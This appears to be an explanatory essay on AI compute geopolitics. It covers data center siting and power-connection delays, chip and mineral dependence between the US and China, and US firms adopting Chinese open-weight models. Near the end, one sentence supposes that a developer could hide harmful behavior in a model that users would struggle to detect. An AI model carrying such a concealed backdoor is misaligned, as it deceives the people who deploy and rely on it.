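Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their sites, electricity, money and supply chains. They calculate what a data center earns over its life and find that the speed of getting power matters most. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million, or over 5 percent of its value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. This makes sense because AI chips lose value quickly, so a government can attract more data centers by approving grid connections quickly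 than by offering ordinary tax breaks.

The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in the comparison, and Germany, where projects take longest, ranks lowest. The order could easily change. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

The ranking creates a problem for a coalition of democracies, because one of the two top-ranked sites is a monarchy. Gulf states offer energy and capital, but they are close to the war with Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an 18-month delay would move the Emirates down to fourth. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout.

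European countries are safer but have little compute to pool. All of Europe's major publicly known AI data centers together seem to have less than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major known sites, and the gigawatt-scale projects planned in Australia and France will at best match what the industry leaders built years earlier. For now, these countries would contribute mainly land, power and money to a coalition, rather than chips. South Korea is a partial exception, since its factories make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

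### Dependence in both directions

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shortage of chips. The estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A car maker buys electronics from a supplier that buys chips, so the tables can trace a shortage from the chip factory to the finished car. Epoch AI modeled a crisis over Taiwan and a breakdown in trade. China is probably more exposed partly because it assembles so many of the world's electronic goods.

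The more exposed country can sometimes hold out longer. A government that controls the press and faces no elections may tolerate a deeper recession than its rival, and a country that expects a cutoff can stockpile.

China has its own leverage through refined minerals. Akimitsu's concentration index for gallium, about 9,800, implies that China produces roughly 99 percent of it (99² ≈ 9,800). In 2025, China's limits on rare earth exports helped end American restrictions on chip-design software after five weeks. This is the clearest case so far of China forcing a retreat, and it did not require AI.

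American pressure will probably last longer, because mineral refineries are much easier to copy than lithography machines, but Chinese pressure may work faster. The November rule could test this. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened to respond.

### Chinese models on American chips

American companies can also become dependent on Chinese AI, since they can download and adapt open-weight models. Price is part of the appeal. Axios reports that Kimi K3 placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broad text ranking by the AI evaluator Arena, and costs 40 percent less. Anthropic, which competes with these models, says that businesses still adopt them less than the leading closed ones.

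Even heavy reliance on Chinese models would give China less power than control over chips gives the United States. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever China's government decides, and can usually switch to another with some effort. But China could withhold later versions, and Anthropic says Chinese developers are already keeping their best models private. A developer could also hide harmful behavior in a model, and users would have trouble finding it.

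The larger benefit to China may be commercial. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. A country short of chips can give its models away and let foreign companies supply the compute to run them. Export controls can't prevent this when the models run on chips that stay in the United States.
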